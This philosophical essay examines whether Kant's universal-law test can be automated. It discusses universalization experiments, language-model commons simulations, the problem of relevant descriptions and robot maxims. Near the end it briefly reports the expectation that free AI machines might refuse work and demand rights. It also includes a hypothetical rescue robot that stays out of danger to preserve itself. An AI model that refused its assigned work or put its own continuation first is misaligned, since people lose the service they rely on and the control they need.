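Here τ measures how strongly the difference in outcomes affects the judgment, and β measures a general tendency to disapprove. Suppose τ is 1 and β is 0. If universal freedom would leave people 3 units worse off than universal restraint, the probability is about 5%. The probability is 50% if it would make no difference and about 95% if it would leave them 3 units better off.

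In the main experiment, 20 people on holiday fish in a lake. A powerful new hook becomes available. The lake can support fewer than three people using it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others have no interest in catching more fish. In another, they all want to use the hook but have decided not to because they worry about the fish.

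The actual result of John's choice is the same in both versions. Yet 76% of participants found it acceptable for him to use the hook when nobody else was interested, and only 44% when everybody was. These figures combine the fishing story with similar ones about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams. In another experiment, everyone else would have liked to use the hook but was committed to traditional methods. John's choice was acceptable to 93% of participants if the lake could support any number of hooks, and to 51% if it could not.

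Not everyone reasons this way. When Levine and colleagues varied the number of interested people, 55% of participants always approved of John's choice and 18% always disapproved. The remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish would begin to suffer. A machine built on the model would therefore imitate a minority of these participants.

### A bad outcome and a failed plan

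Another of the experiments separates the question of whether the outcome would be bad from the question of whether an agent can will the maxim. John now runs a motorized tour boat on the lake and can make more money with a new engine oil. The fishermen would like to use it too, but if they all did, the oil would kill the fish. John doesn't need fish, and 90% of the people asked agreed that he would be no less likely to achieve his goal if everyone used the oil.

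On the practical reading, John's maxim contains no contradiction in conception. But his choice was acceptable to 42% of participants when the fishermen had an interest in the oil, compared with 71% when they did not. Levine and colleagues conclude that people consider everyone's welfare, not only whether the agent's plan would defeat itself.

Conversely, the model can predict that people will accept an action that fails O'Neill's test. Suppose that most loans in a town are ruinous, and everybody would be better off if lending stopped. If all the borrowers made false promises, lending would stop, so the model predicts that people will find false promises acceptable. Kant's borrower still fails O'Neill's test, whether or not loans are good for people, because he wants a loan and could not get one if everyone made false promises.

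The model also depends on what other people happen to want, which O'Neill regards as the basic mistake of the golden rule and similar principles. If the other fishermen no longer wanted a bigger catch, John's act would become acceptable even though his own principle had not changed.

Rawls's procedure is closer than O'Neill's to Levine and colleagues' model. An agent who did not know whether they would be the tour operator or a fisherman might well refuse to will a lake without fish, at least if the fishermen depended on the fish for their livelihoods. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of research on moral thinking, likewise classifies this kind of universalization as reasoning about what everyone could agree to. But Rawls has the agent compare worlds by true human needs, while Levine and colleagues count any gain or loss.

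### Fishing with language models

Levine's fishing problem soon became a test for language models. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource. In one scenario, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, learn what the others took, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the agents take no more than 10 tons each, the lake recovers fully every month. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

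Most models overfished immediately. The best, GPT-4o, kept its resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs across three scenarios. Piatti and colleagues suspected that the agents were not working out the long-term effects of greed, so they added a sentence to each agent's memory: "if everyone takes more than f(t), the shared resources will decrease next month". The simulation replaces f(t) with the largest sustainable catch. With this sentence added, the resource lasted four months longer on average.

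The researchers describe this as universalization, but the sentence does not prompt the agents to consider a maxim or what they could will. It also gives them the sustainable catch, which they would otherwise have to calculate. In a separate test of the models' abilities, those that were better at calculating this catch, assuming everyone took the same amount, also tended to survive longer. Researchers could test whether the thought of everyone acting alike matters by comparing this prompt with one that states only how much the lake can spare.

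In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiment and added newer models. The table gives the average number of months survived, out of 12, over only a few runs of each model.

| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 |
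| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

Two other results suggest that the prompt works mainly by giving the agents information. GPT-4o survived all 12 months with or without the prompt, but with it the average catch per agent over the year rose from 71 tons to 116, close to the sustainable maximum of 120. An appeal to conscience would be unlikely to increase the catch, but the agents had been fishing too cautiously, and the prompt showed them how much more they could take.

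Curvo and colleagues also tested an inverted version of the problem, in which agents sharing a house had to remove trash before the house became unlivable. The mathematics is the same as in the fishing scenario. Yet most of the models that had depleted the lake's fish kept the house livable for 12 months without a universalization prompt. They included Llama-2-13B, which had failed at fishing even with the prompt. Some of the agents proposed taking turns, as people do with household chores. The setting apparently affected the models' behavior more than the structure of the problem did.

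In GovSim, it is also hard to tell morality from prudence, because an agent that cares only about its own catch has a reason to preserve the lake. A scenario like John's tour boat would separate the two, since one agent could profit from ruining the lake for everyone else.

### A Kantian term in a payoff function

Economists have a more exact way to ask what would happen if others acted as I do. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, use a formula for an agent called *homo moralis*, who values a strategy x at

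(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x) − envy − guilt.

π(x, y) is the agent's expected payoff if the other player does what the agent expects, and π(x, x) is the payoff if the other player uses the agent's own strategy. The number κ (kappa) measures how much weight the agent gives to the universalized case. The last two terms subtract something when the other player earns more (envy) or less (guilt).

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o play simple games for points and compared it with human players from an earlier study. When it moved first in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people. But its estimated κ was 0.05, against 0.10 for people. The model cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, so its behaviour fitted a fixed habit of cooperating, combined with a strong dislike of coming out ahead, better than it fitted reasoning about what would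 happen if everyone acted alike. Two models trained for reasoning, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly cooperated, except in accepting offers in a bargaining game.

A high κ would not make an agent Kantian in O'Neill's sense. In one of the games, two players who cooperate get 45 points each. If the first cooperates and the second defects, the first gets 10 and the second 90. Players are equally likely to move first or second, so if both cooperate when moving first but exploit anyone who cooperates with them, each averages (10 + 90) / 2 = 50 points. An agent with κ = 1 and no envy or guilt would therefore prefer mutual exploitation to mutual cooperation. If mutual cooperation gave each player 75 points, the same agent would choose to cooperate. The calculation does not test whether betraying someone's trust is a principle that everyone could act on.

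Lu and colleagues then trained versions of GPT-4o on choices calculated from this kind of formula and tested them as rival sellers. When the instructions encouraged competition, the "moral" version set prices well below the normal competitive level. It is hard to see how this follows from the formula, which includes only the two sellers' payoffs and not the benefit to customers. Two sellers who charge the same price earn most when that price is high, so the Kantian term should push prices up. The model seems to have learned something other than the preference its designers specified.

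All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Far more capable models now exist, but they may not do better. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which reviews later experiments, reports that stronger reasoning does not reliably lead to cooperation, and that capable models can fail to coordinate even when they would lose nothing by coordinating.

Some researchers have moved further from Kant's question. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026), a study of four models, measures universalizability by whether a model applies the same principles in different contexts. This consistency is useful in a machine, and people who make exceptions for themselves lack it. But a model that advised every borrower to make a false promise would be perfectly consistent, and its advice would still fail Kant's test.

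## Who decides how the maxim is described?

In every system so far, a person has to describe the act before the machine can judge it. The choice of description matters because Kant's test universalizes a description, and every act has many true ones. If Karli makes a false promise, a programmer could truthfully describe her act as lying to a friend, borrowing money or uttering a sentence in Jan's kitchen. Each description produces a different maxim, which may receive a different verdict. Philosophers call this the problem of relevant descriptions. Mark Timmons (1997), in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, notes that simple utilitarianism avoids it, because an act produces the same amount of happiness however anyone describes it.

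In an extreme example from Olson, Karli murders Jan to get a job, and in doing so also destroys a collection of cells. Olson's proof against the murder relies on the background fact that murdering a rival secures a job only if nobody murders the murderer. There is no such fact about destroying cells, so if the programmer writes the maxim as destroying a collection of cells in order to be hired over Jan, the proof no longer works and the maxim may pass.

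An agent's knowledge limits how their maxim can be described. *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests* points out that people can only have maxims built from concepts they possess, so nobody in ancient Greece had a maxim about cells. But ignorance can also keep important facts out of a maxim. Oedipus, whom Olson mentions, killed a stranger on the road without knowing that the man was his father.

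### A lie that passes and a tennis game that fails

Singh's example of tailoring is a man whose maxim is to lie for easy money when his name is John Doe. If everyone acted on this maxim, only people called John Doe would lie. They are too few to destroy trust, so the lie would still work and the maxim would pass.

This detail may not be enough, however. Rawls assumes that everyone in the universalized world knows the law, so a lender there could ask for a name and turn away every John Doe. To pass, a liar needs a rare detail that the victim cannot discover. Suppose a gambler lies to lenders only on mornings after he has dreamt of a white horse, because he thinks such lies are lucky. If everyone short of money did the same, there would be few lies on any given day, and lenders could not tell which borrowers were lying, so they would go on lending and the gambler would get his loan.

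John Doe cannot escape in this way under Singh's own definitions, but only because they do not connect the circumstances with each person, so everyone lies, whatever their name. Correcting this mistake would make tailoring possible.

The opposite error is to forbid something harmless. In a stock example, someone plays tennis on Sundays at ten, when the neighbours are at church, to get a court without waiting. If everyone who wanted to avoid waiting did the same, there would be a queue and the plan would defeat its own purpose. On the practical reading, the player therefore has a strict duty to stay away, even though the game wrongs nobody. The liar's plan and the tennis player's fail the test for the same reason, which is that each works only because other people behave differently, although the liar exploits other people's honesty and the player only uses a court that would otherwise be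 empty.

Changing the wording can reverse either result.

| Maxim | If everyone acted on it | Result on the practical reading |
|---|---|---|
| After dreaming of a white horse, lie to get a loan | Few people lie, and lenders keep lending | passes |
| When short of money, lie to get a loan | Lenders stop believing borrowers | fails |
| When short of money, do whatever brings some in | Most people work or borrow honestly | probably passes |
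| On Sundays at ten, play tennis to avoid waiting | The courts fill up | fails |
| When the courts are quiet, play tennis to avoid waiting | Players spread out over the week | passes |

A programmer could not solve the problem by always choosing the more general maxim. This would help the tennis player, but it would also permit the lie once the maxim became general enough to cover honest work.

### Do the agent's own reasons settle the matter?

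In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill argued that Kant's test already identifies the relevant description, because it applies to the maxim on which the agent acts. Karli is not thinking about cells, so they are irrelevant. Timmons explains that because agents can be ignorant, biased or self-deceived, O'Neill had to conclude that the test shows only whether someone has decided rightly, not whether the act is right. A landlord who turns away foreigners may sincerely believe that he is only avoiding unreliable tenants, and he would test that maxim.

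O'Neill suggested that agents should try to correct such distortions. Timmons replies that this requires knowing which mistakes matter. Nobody thinks the landlord has to find out what his neurons are doing when he reads an application, though he doesn't know that either.

O'Neill's later distinction between underlying principles and surface intentions handles the simple cases better. We can look for the underlying principle by asking what the agent would do if a detail changed, as Hooker and Kim do with their ambulance driver. If John Doe changed his name, he would presumably go on lying. If the neighbours went to church on Saturday, the tennis player would play on Saturday. The name and the day are therefore surface details. But Timmons objects that maxims can be more or less general, and it isn't clear where to stop generalizing. John Doe might also give up lying if somebody offered him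 a well-paid job. Perhaps his underlying principle is to do whatever brings in money, which probably passes the universalizability test.

Rawls's requirement that a maxim be sincere and rational excludes most maxims tailored to pass the universalizability test. John Doe's name is not his reason for lying, so a maxim that mentions it is insincere. The gambler's maxim is harder to exclude because his dream is one of his reasons. Rawls also judges whether a maxim is rational partly by the agent's own beliefs, so a superstitious plan may be rational for a superstitious man. The requirement does not help the tennis player, since her plan is sincere and rational but still fails the test.

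O'Neill and Rawls both rely on facts about the agent, but a machine may have no reasons of its own to be sincere about. Singh imagines an AI-operated drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory, given that shrapnel could hit civilians in the hospital next door. Singh's maxim for the drone mentions the hospital. If an officer wrote a maxim that left it out, we could not correct the officer by asking what the drone really had in mind. We could examine the officer's reasons instead, but the officer may honestly not have thought about the hospital. We would still need to know whether the maxim should mention it.

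### Learning what to notice

Barbara Herman's answer is that before people test any maxim, they have already learned through moral education which features of a situation matter. She calls what they learn "rules of moral salience". Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, explains that these rules pick out features that need moral attention, such as the fact that someone will be hurt or deceived, but do not determine what is right or how much each consideration weighs. The rules shape how people see a situation, so an officer with a good moral education would notice the hospital.

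These rules would pick out John Doe's deception and ignore his name. They may also explain why the tennis player need not worry, since someone who just wants a game of tennis has no moral question to ask. Timmons quotes Herman's view that the test does not produce moral conclusions from maxims without moral content.

But people grow up with different rules for what to notice. A slave owner's son might learn to notice an insult from an equal but not the whipping of a slave. Herman grounds the rules in the moral law, which should exclude rules like the son's, but Sanwoolu finds no solid basis for this in Kant's texts. Grounding the rules this way would also be hard to program. If the moral law is the universal law test, the machine would need the test's verdicts to choose the descriptions that produce them.

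Sanwoolu prefers the philosopher Sabina Vaccarino Bremner's account of practical judgment, in which general principles and particular cases correct each other. Suppose someone promised under duress to give Toby $5,000. They begin with the maxim of always keeping promises, then consider the duress and revise the maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress. Sanwoolu says everyone could act on the revised maxim.

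Most people would agree that the promise does not bind, but the practical reading may not give this result. Suppose Toby used threats to extract the promise, and the victim made it only to get away. If everyone broke such promises, Toby would know this and demand cash on the spot. The victim could no longer escape by making an empty promise, just as Kant's borrower could no longer get a loan by making one.

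It is also hard to distinguish a correction from an excuse. "I may break promises made under duress" has the same form as "I may break promises made on a Tuesday". People with good judgment know which detail matters, but Sanwoolu gives no rule that a program could use to distinguish the two maxims.

### Using the Formula of Humanity to choose the details

Timmons proposes using the Formula of Humanity to decide what belongs in a maxim. On this view, the Formula of Humanity explains what makes acts right or wrong by how they affect rational agency in oneself and others, while the Formula of Universal Law is a procedure for finding out whether an act is right. For the procedure to be reliable, the agent should include in the maxim all the features of the act that bear on humanity, and no others. Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* supplies many of these features, because its system of duties covers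 kinds of act such as lying, servility and ingratitude.

This gives good results in the simple cases. John Doe's name and the gambler's dream have no bearing on anyone's rational agency, so only the lie for money remains. The tennis player's maxim loses the reference to Sundays at ten that made it fail. In the case of the murderer at the door, the maxim must mention both the lie and the innocent person's life, and Timmons thinks everyone could act on it.

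But the list of relevant features cannot be completely fixed. Timmons mentions Kant's question of whether people should economize in youth or only in old age. A person's age matters to that question but may be irrelevant to other questions, so a program would have to work out which features bear on humanity in each case.

An obvious objection is that the reasoning is circular, because the maxim already contains moral judgments when the test is applied. Timmons replies that Kant never meant the test to work on morally neutral descriptions. The maxims in Kant's examples already have moral content, and the test helps people notice when they are making an unjustified exception for themselves. It also gives them an impartial way to think about cases with moral reasons on both sides.

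This is a reasonable defense of Kant, but it makes the universal law test less useful for automation. A machine that could recognize every feature that bears on humanity would already have made most of the moral judgments, and it might have less need for a procedure that guards against selfish exceptions. The philosopher Marcus Singer, whom Timmons quotes, complained that we cannot tell whether an act treats someone merely as a means until we have decided whether it is wrong. Lindner and Bentzen's program avoids that circle by using a definition, but its verdicts depend on whether the programmer attaches the harm to the act or to a consequence. Using the program to select the details of a maxim would therefore require another choice of description.

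### Should the maxim include circumstances?

Singh includes circumstances in the maxim, admits that this allows tailoring, and leaves it to later researchers to find heuristics for deciding which circumstances matter. Olson leaves circumstances out to avoid tailoring, and hopes to find a safe way to add them later.

Sanwoolu discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy that shows what a logic misses if it leaves out circumstances. Causing someone pain is wrong. It is not wrong if the pain is a legal punishment for an offence, but it is wrong if the court convicted an innocent person. In Olson's logic, a programmer could express these distinctions only by building them into the act or the purpose, for example by treating "punish a guilty person" as a single act.

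Leaving out circumstances does not prevent tailoring either, because the programmer can make the purpose as narrow as they like. Suppose Karli wants the fare to her great-aunt's ninetieth birthday party. If the programmer writes this purpose as a single predicate, the universal law is that everyone who wants the fare to such a party makes a false promise. Few people would make one, and if they kept their reason to themselves, lenders would not know whom to doubt. Olson's logic would still forbid Karli's maxim, but only because one of its background facts implies that a single false promise ends all trust.

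Singh's choice therefore seems better, since a machine can discard an irrelevant detail but cannot use one that is missing from its input. But choosing the details takes social knowledge. Singh describes an objection to Kant about a man who wants to marry another man in order to spend his life with him, and whose maxim gives the circumstance as "when I am a man". Critics say that this maxim fails because people would stop having children if all men married men. Kantians often reply that the correct circumstance is "when I love a man", which would give a maxim everyone could act on. Singh points out that this correction depends on knowing that people generally marry for love. On the practical reading, though, the original maxim seems to pass too, because two husbands could still spend their lives together if all men married men.

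To make the program usable in practice, Singh would add an input parser that turns a real situation into a maxim and an output parser that turns the verdict into an instruction. Singh describes input parsing as an open problem and suggests that machine learning might help.

### Can a language model write the maxim?

Sanwoolu argues that language models already have something that functions like practical judgment. They are built on the transformer, a type of neural network that weighs each word in a text against the others, so they can interpret "lies" differently in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down". Sanwoolu compares this to a person deciding which general concept fits a particular case, and suggests that a similar ability could help a model form maxims. Sanwoolu does not claim that such a model would be a moral agent or act from duty.

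To try this out, Sanwoolu told Google's Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for Harry's maxim and whether it could be universalized. Sanwoolu then asked for other possible maxims. The table paraphrases Gemini's 2024 answers.

| Harry's maxim, according to Gemini | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| I will bake in an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy | fails |
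| I will use the appliances I have, however inefficient they are | probably fails |
| I will use this oven because I cannot afford a better one | depends on the wording and the context |
| I will use this oven once, but work towards a more sustainable solution | more likely to pass |

Sanwoolu sees some sensitivity to context here, because Gemini considered that Harry might be poor. But Sanwoolu's question mentioned neither Harry's income nor his plans, so Gemini had to invent them. The answers have the same problem of relevant descriptions and don't solve it, since the verdict on Harry depends on which invented reason we accept.

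Sanwoolu proposes training models through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behaviour. The system would observe people who act as Kant recommends. But people with different maxims can behave the same way. Two grocers may both charge fair prices, one out of honesty and the other for fear of losing customers, and their sales records would look the same.

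*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models notice what is morally relevant. Six models and a group of lay people tried to identify the morally relevant features of short stories, and other people compared their answers. On stories from earlier research, four models did better than the lay people and none did worse. On new stories, which used less morally loaded language and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, three models did worse than the lay people and none did better.

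Kilov and colleagues explain that people who write moral test cases usually do much of the work of identifying the morally relevant facts, by leaving out details such as the weather and the furniture and by using words like "steal" and "lie" that signal what matters morally. The examples that Singh and Olson give their systems are also described this way. When a description already includes "false promise", the system doesn't have to identify that a promise was false or that this matters.

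Newer models seem less easily distracted. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models list the relevant features of 1,000 short cases, first alone and then with irrelevant details, unrelated stories or old chat histories added. On a scale of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, lists for the same case with and without the additions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. However, the additions often changed how many features a model listed.

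These scores measure stability, not correctness. As Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, a model that always gave the same generic answer would get a perfect score. They also admit that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes. This is a serious limitation here because one detail can reverse a Kantian verdict. Two lists about the promise to Toby could have almost the same meaning overall, even if only one mentioned the duress.

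*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, reports that the values models express can be highly sensitive to the wording of a prompt. A model that is supposed to find the right description of a maxim may therefore depend on how the user described the case.

### Translation or choice?

Some researchers already use language models to write the logic as well. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the language model Gemma-4 31B finds moral dilemmas in a text and encodes the competing duties for Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together. The researchers instruct the model to make the two duties mutually exclusive when possible. If Z3 then reports a conflict, the model may only have followed its instructions, and the person in the story might still have been able to fulfill both duties.

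Translation into logic is probably no longer the main obstacle. John Doe's universalized maxim, for example, takes only one line:

∀x((Jx ∧ Nx) → Lx).

In words, everyone who is called John Doe (J) and needs money (N) lies to get it (L). A model can easily write this formula with or without J.

Mathematicians who check a proof with a theorem prover have usually agreed beforehand on what the theorem says, but there is no comparable agreement about which maxim describes an act. If someone left the hospital out of the drone's maxim, the proof that the drone may bomb the factory could still be valid, and a theorem prover, which can find gaps in a proof, would not detect the omission.

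A language model could still help by writing many maxims for the same act and having a theorem prover test each one. If the verdict on Karli's promise is the same whether the maxim describes her as lying to Jan, to a friend or to a lender, the choice between those descriptions does not matter. If the verdict on the drone changes when the maxim mentions the hospital, the system can flag this for the people responsible. They would still have to decide which descriptions to take seriously, because almost any act has a maxim that passes if enough details are added to it.

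## What must a machine know about the world and about the agent's needs?

Even with a well-described maxim, a machine has to work out what would happen if everyone acted on it. O'Neill counts the normal, predictable results, while Rawls looks for the state society would eventually settle into, and the two can differ. Suppose commuters resolve to take the bus whenever petrol is expensive, to get to work on time for less money. If everyone did so tomorrow, the buses would fill up and many people would be late. A few years later, the bus company would probably have bought more buses, and the plan would work. O'Neill could reply that the extra buses are predictable too, but then the programmer has to decide how far ahead the machine should look.

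The programmer also has to decide what stays the same. Millgram notes that accounts of the procedure usually require the agent to leave as much of the known world unchanged as possible, as we do when we ask what would have happened if it had rained yesterday. This rule doesn't settle whether to hold the size of the bus fleet fixed or treat it as one of the results.

### One premise about trust

To judge false promises, the machine mainly needs to know how people react to lying. O'Neill, Singh and Olson each rely on a premise about this, but they differ widely on when people stop believing promises.

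| | What is enough to end belief |
|---|---|
| O'Neill | Everyone who needs money makes false promises of repayment |
| Singh | Everyone makes the same false statement |
| Olson | One person makes one false promise |

Without the premise, none of their arguments can show that universal lying would make the liar's plan fail. Singh considers the premise so widely accepted that most philosophers do not bother to justify it.

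Under Olson's version, a machine would forbid even honest borrowing if its facts included a single false promise to repay a loan, made by anyone at any time. By Olson's premise, one such promise means that nobody believes any promise of repayment. Promises bring in money only if people believe them, so no promise can get Karli the money to travel. But Olson's rules also require that anyone who acts for a purpose does something that causes it. If Karli sincerely promises to repay Jan in order to get the money, her maxim therefore conflicts with the facts, and the logic forbids it.

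### Passengers who keep believing

Millgram (2003) tests the premise that lying destroys trust against the example of airlines, which routinely publish schedules they know they cannot meet. Their maxim is roughly to announce impossible schedules when this lets them use their capital more efficiently, in order to increase revenue. If lying destroyed trust in the way Kant's argument requires, passengers would have stopped believing the schedules. Instead, they still plan their days around the arrival times, get upset when flights are late, and are unprepared when they miss connections.

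The effect differs in other practices. Millgram thinks that people routinely lie to get loans, and that mortgage lenders therefore rely on collateral. Academics who read letters of recommendation know that the praise is inflated, but they don't discount it nearly enough. So the premise is about right for mortgages, half right for references and wrong for flights. A machine would need a separate estimate for each practice.

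The example does not technically contradict Singh's premise, because the passengers do not make the false statement themselves. For the same reason, the premise cannot be used against the airlines.

Rawls expects everyone in the universalized world to know the law that the maxim has become, because they learn from experience and remember the past. Millgram's airline passengers have also had plenty of experience. That is a reply to a defender of Rawls, who could object that the airport is a poor example because real passengers may never have thought about how airlines draw up schedules.

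### Should the machine use real people or rational ones?

Millgram describes two ways for a Kantian to respond. One is to treat the premise as empirical and accept whatever moral conclusions follow from the psychological facts. The airlines' maxim then passes at least the contradiction in conception test, because their plan works even when every airline does the same. This result is unattractive because it makes a lie easier to justify the more gullible its victims are. A Kantian might still look for a contradiction in the will, arguing that everybody needs reliable information to pursue their ends. But on the usual classification, honesty about schedules would then be an imperfect duty, and the airline could choose when to be honest.

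The other response treats the premise as a rule about how people *should* reason. A rational agent should stop believing what others say once the practice of lying is obvious. Millgram finds this more Kantian in spirit, and points out that Kant often states rules for thinking as if he were describing an idealized mind. On this reading, rational passengers would add the usual delay to every published arrival time. An optimistic schedule would then sell no extra tickets, so the airlines' maxim would defeat its own purpose.

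This gives a better verdict on the airlines, but it is open to O'Neill's complaint about idealization because it assumes something false about real passengers. It can also make a machine too lenient. Suppose a drug company decides to print its warnings in tiny type, in order to save paper while keeping patients safe. If every company did this, ideally rational patients would still read every word, so the maxim would pass. Real patients would skip the warnings, and some would take the wrong dose.

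A programmer could use the rational standard to decide whether a deception would work and the empirical standard to decide whether a precaution would work. This handles both examples, but someone first has to tell the machine which maxims are deceptions. Making that classification requires a judgment about how to describe the act, which comes close to the moral question the test is meant to answer.

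### How much lying is too much?

"All" and "some" cannot express that a practice survives occasional lying, so Olson plans to add generalized quantifiers such as "few" and "most", which compare the sizes of groups. For example, "most A are B" is true if more As are B than are not.

First-order logic can express that at least a given number of things have some property. For example, if Lx means "x lies", then ∃x∃y(x ≠ y ∧ Lx ∧ Ly) means that at least two people lie. A programmer could write "at least 501 people lie" in the same way, which would mean "most" in a town of 1,000 but not in a town of 2,000. No single formula of this kind means "most" for groups of every size. A user of Isabelle/HOL could define "most" directly, because higher-order logic can express statements about sets and their sizes.

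The harder task is to choose the group and the number. A general version of the premise would be that trust ends when

|A ∩ B| > t · |A|,

where A is the set of promises that lenders have in view, B is the set of false promises, |A| is the number of promises in A, and t is the share of lies that trust can survive. With t = ½, the formula says that trust ends when most of the promises in A are false.

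Suppose 1,000 people in a town ask for a loan of $100, and 50 of them know they cannot repay it. In the universalized world of Kant's borrower, all 50 make a false promise. If A contains only those 50 promises, all of them are false and trust collapses, but if A contains all 1,000 promises made to lenders, only 5% are false. The larger group seems the right one, because lenders in the universalized world know that people who cannot repay will lie but may not know who those people are.

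A lender can then estimate t from the interest that honest borrowers will accept. The table assumes that liars repay nothing and leaves out the lender's other costs.

| Liars among 1,000 borrowers | Interest the lender needs to break even |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.3% |
| 200 | 25% |
| 500 | 100% |

If honest borrowers refuse to pay more than 25% interest, lending can continue with up to 200 liars. With 50 liars, lenders charge everyone a little more, and the lies still work because liars don't plan to repay and so don't mind the higher rate. With more than 200, the honest borrowers leave and only the liars remain, so lenders stop lending.

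On the practical reading, the borrower's maxim would pass in a town where one applicant in twenty is desperate and fail where one in four is. Few Kantians would accept that the wrongness of a lie depends on the local economy. They could broaden the maxim to making false promises whenever doing so is advantageous, in which case most of the 1,000 applicants would lie, but they would need a reason to choose the broader description.

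Even with default reasoning, somebody has to set a number for how much evidence of lying should make the machine stop assuming trust. The psychologists' fishing story stated how many hooks the lake could support, but there is no such figure for lenders or passengers, and their limits can change.

### An agent that needs no help

The duty to help depends on facts about the agent as well as the world, such as Olson's premise that nobody stays alive without help. Such facts hold for human beings but not for every possible agent. Millgram makes the same point about violence with the cartoon character Wile E. Coyote. The New Kantians' argument against violence would not work for him, because he recovers from injuries so quickly that they hardly interrupt his plans.

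A program with a backup copy could likewise will a world of universal violence without giving up much of its own ability to act, because its owner can restore it if somebody deletes it. A machine that tested violence only against its own needs might therefore classify violence as permissible.

Most machines depend on people for electricity and repairs, but they usually get these from an owner or under a contract. By contrast, in Millgram's examples of help, someone lifts the other end of a kitchen table or a stranger gives directions. A delivery robot stuck at the kerb, waiting for a passer-by to free it, needs this kind of help too. Even for humans, the argument requires only that a world without help obstruct *enough* of the projects a rational person might adopt, so the machine needs another threshold.

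Olson's logic also has a problem with machines because it includes the rule that anyone who wills anything is alive. If we enter a robot as the agent and add the fact that it is not alive, every maxim we test produces a contradiction, so the robot may neither deliver a parcel nor refrain from delivering it. A programmer could let "alive" mean "in working order" for robots. But a robot that can maintain itself can will that nobody help it without willing its own end, so it avoids the contradiction that arose in Karli's case.

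### Whose maxim is it?

Sanwoolu wants to apply Kant's test to the maxims that govern a machine's own actions, but the examples are all human maxims. The maxim that Gemini examined belonged to Harry, the man with the inefficient oven. The others belong to a person who hoards resources and a doctor who looks for a drug that treats diabetes without harming the patient. The difference between human and machine maxims matters once the verdict depends on the agent's needs.

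Suppose a robot delivers parcels and never needs favours from anyone. Its maxim is never to stop for people in trouble, so that it can deliver on time. The maxim passes if the robot tests it as its own, because a world without help does not hinder the robot. But it fails if the robot tests it as any human's, because humans cannot count on managing alone.

The robot could also test the maxim as its user's. But Millgram notes that someone could be wealthy enough to pay for all the help they need. If O'Neill's test lets such a person rely on that fact, the rich user's robot may drive on while a poorer neighbour's robot has to stop. Rawls would prevent this by not letting users take their wealth into account.

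Judging a robot's maxim by human needs can give the wrong answer. Suppose a rescue robot stands outside a burning house with a child inside. The fire could destroy the robot, but the fire brigade has a backup of its software and a spare body. The robot's maxim is to stay out of burning buildings in order to avoid being destroyed. For a human, this maxim plausibly passes, because even Rawls's rule of mutual aid excuses people who would become needy themselves by helping. But the robot would be using an excuse that depends on the human need to survive. Benossi and Bernecker, who examine robots from a Kantian standpoint, point out that if robots were moral persons, we could not make them sacrifice themselves to protect human lives.

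| Needs used in the test | Never stop to help, to deliver on time | Stay out of burning buildings, to avoid being destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's only | passes | passes |
| Any human's | fails | passes |
| A human's for the person in trouble, the robot's for the helper | fails | fails |

The bottom row gives the most sensible results. There, human needs determine what help must be available, and facts about the robot determine how much of a burden helping would be. This approach fits Rawls's procedure more easily than O'Neill's, because Rawls's already compares worlds by people's needs. It is like asking Rawls's agent to choose without knowing whether they will be the child or the robot.

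One could also treat the programmer as the agent, as Hooker and Kim do. The programmer is human and needs help, so a maxim of building robots that never help anyone would probably fail the universalizability test. This approach works better for rules written in advance than for new plans a machine forms while operating.

### Can a machine contradict its own will?

Borrowing human needs raises the objection that a machine may have no will of its own to contradict. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens posed a related dilemma in 2009. As White explains in *Autonomous Reboot*, Tonkens holds that a Kantian moral agent must be both rational and free. A machine whose rules determine everything it does is not such an agent, but a free machine can act immorally, and people in machine ethics want a machine that never does.

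Tonkens also argues that building a Kantian machine would violate the categorical imperative, because people would create it for human purposes and so treat it merely as a means. They would expect it to obey a moral rule that prohibited its creation, while exempting themselves from that rule. If the machine applied the rule to its own origin, it would have to regard its existence as morally abhorrent.

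Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, answer the related worry that moral machines would be slaves. They argue that people may use simple machines with limited moral abilities as tools, because such machines have no important moral status. A conscious machine with free will would deserve rights like ours. They think this is a reason not to mistreat it, but not a reason to avoid creating it, just as the wrongness of enslaving children is no reason to avoid having them.

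Parents may hope that a child will look after them in old age, and they do nothing wrong as long as they also value the child for its own sake. This is a good answer to the charge that creating a free agent for a purpose treats it merely as a means. It is harder to apply to a company that builds free agents for sale, because the customer presumably expects them to work. Formosa and Ryan expect that such machines might refuse to work and demand rights.

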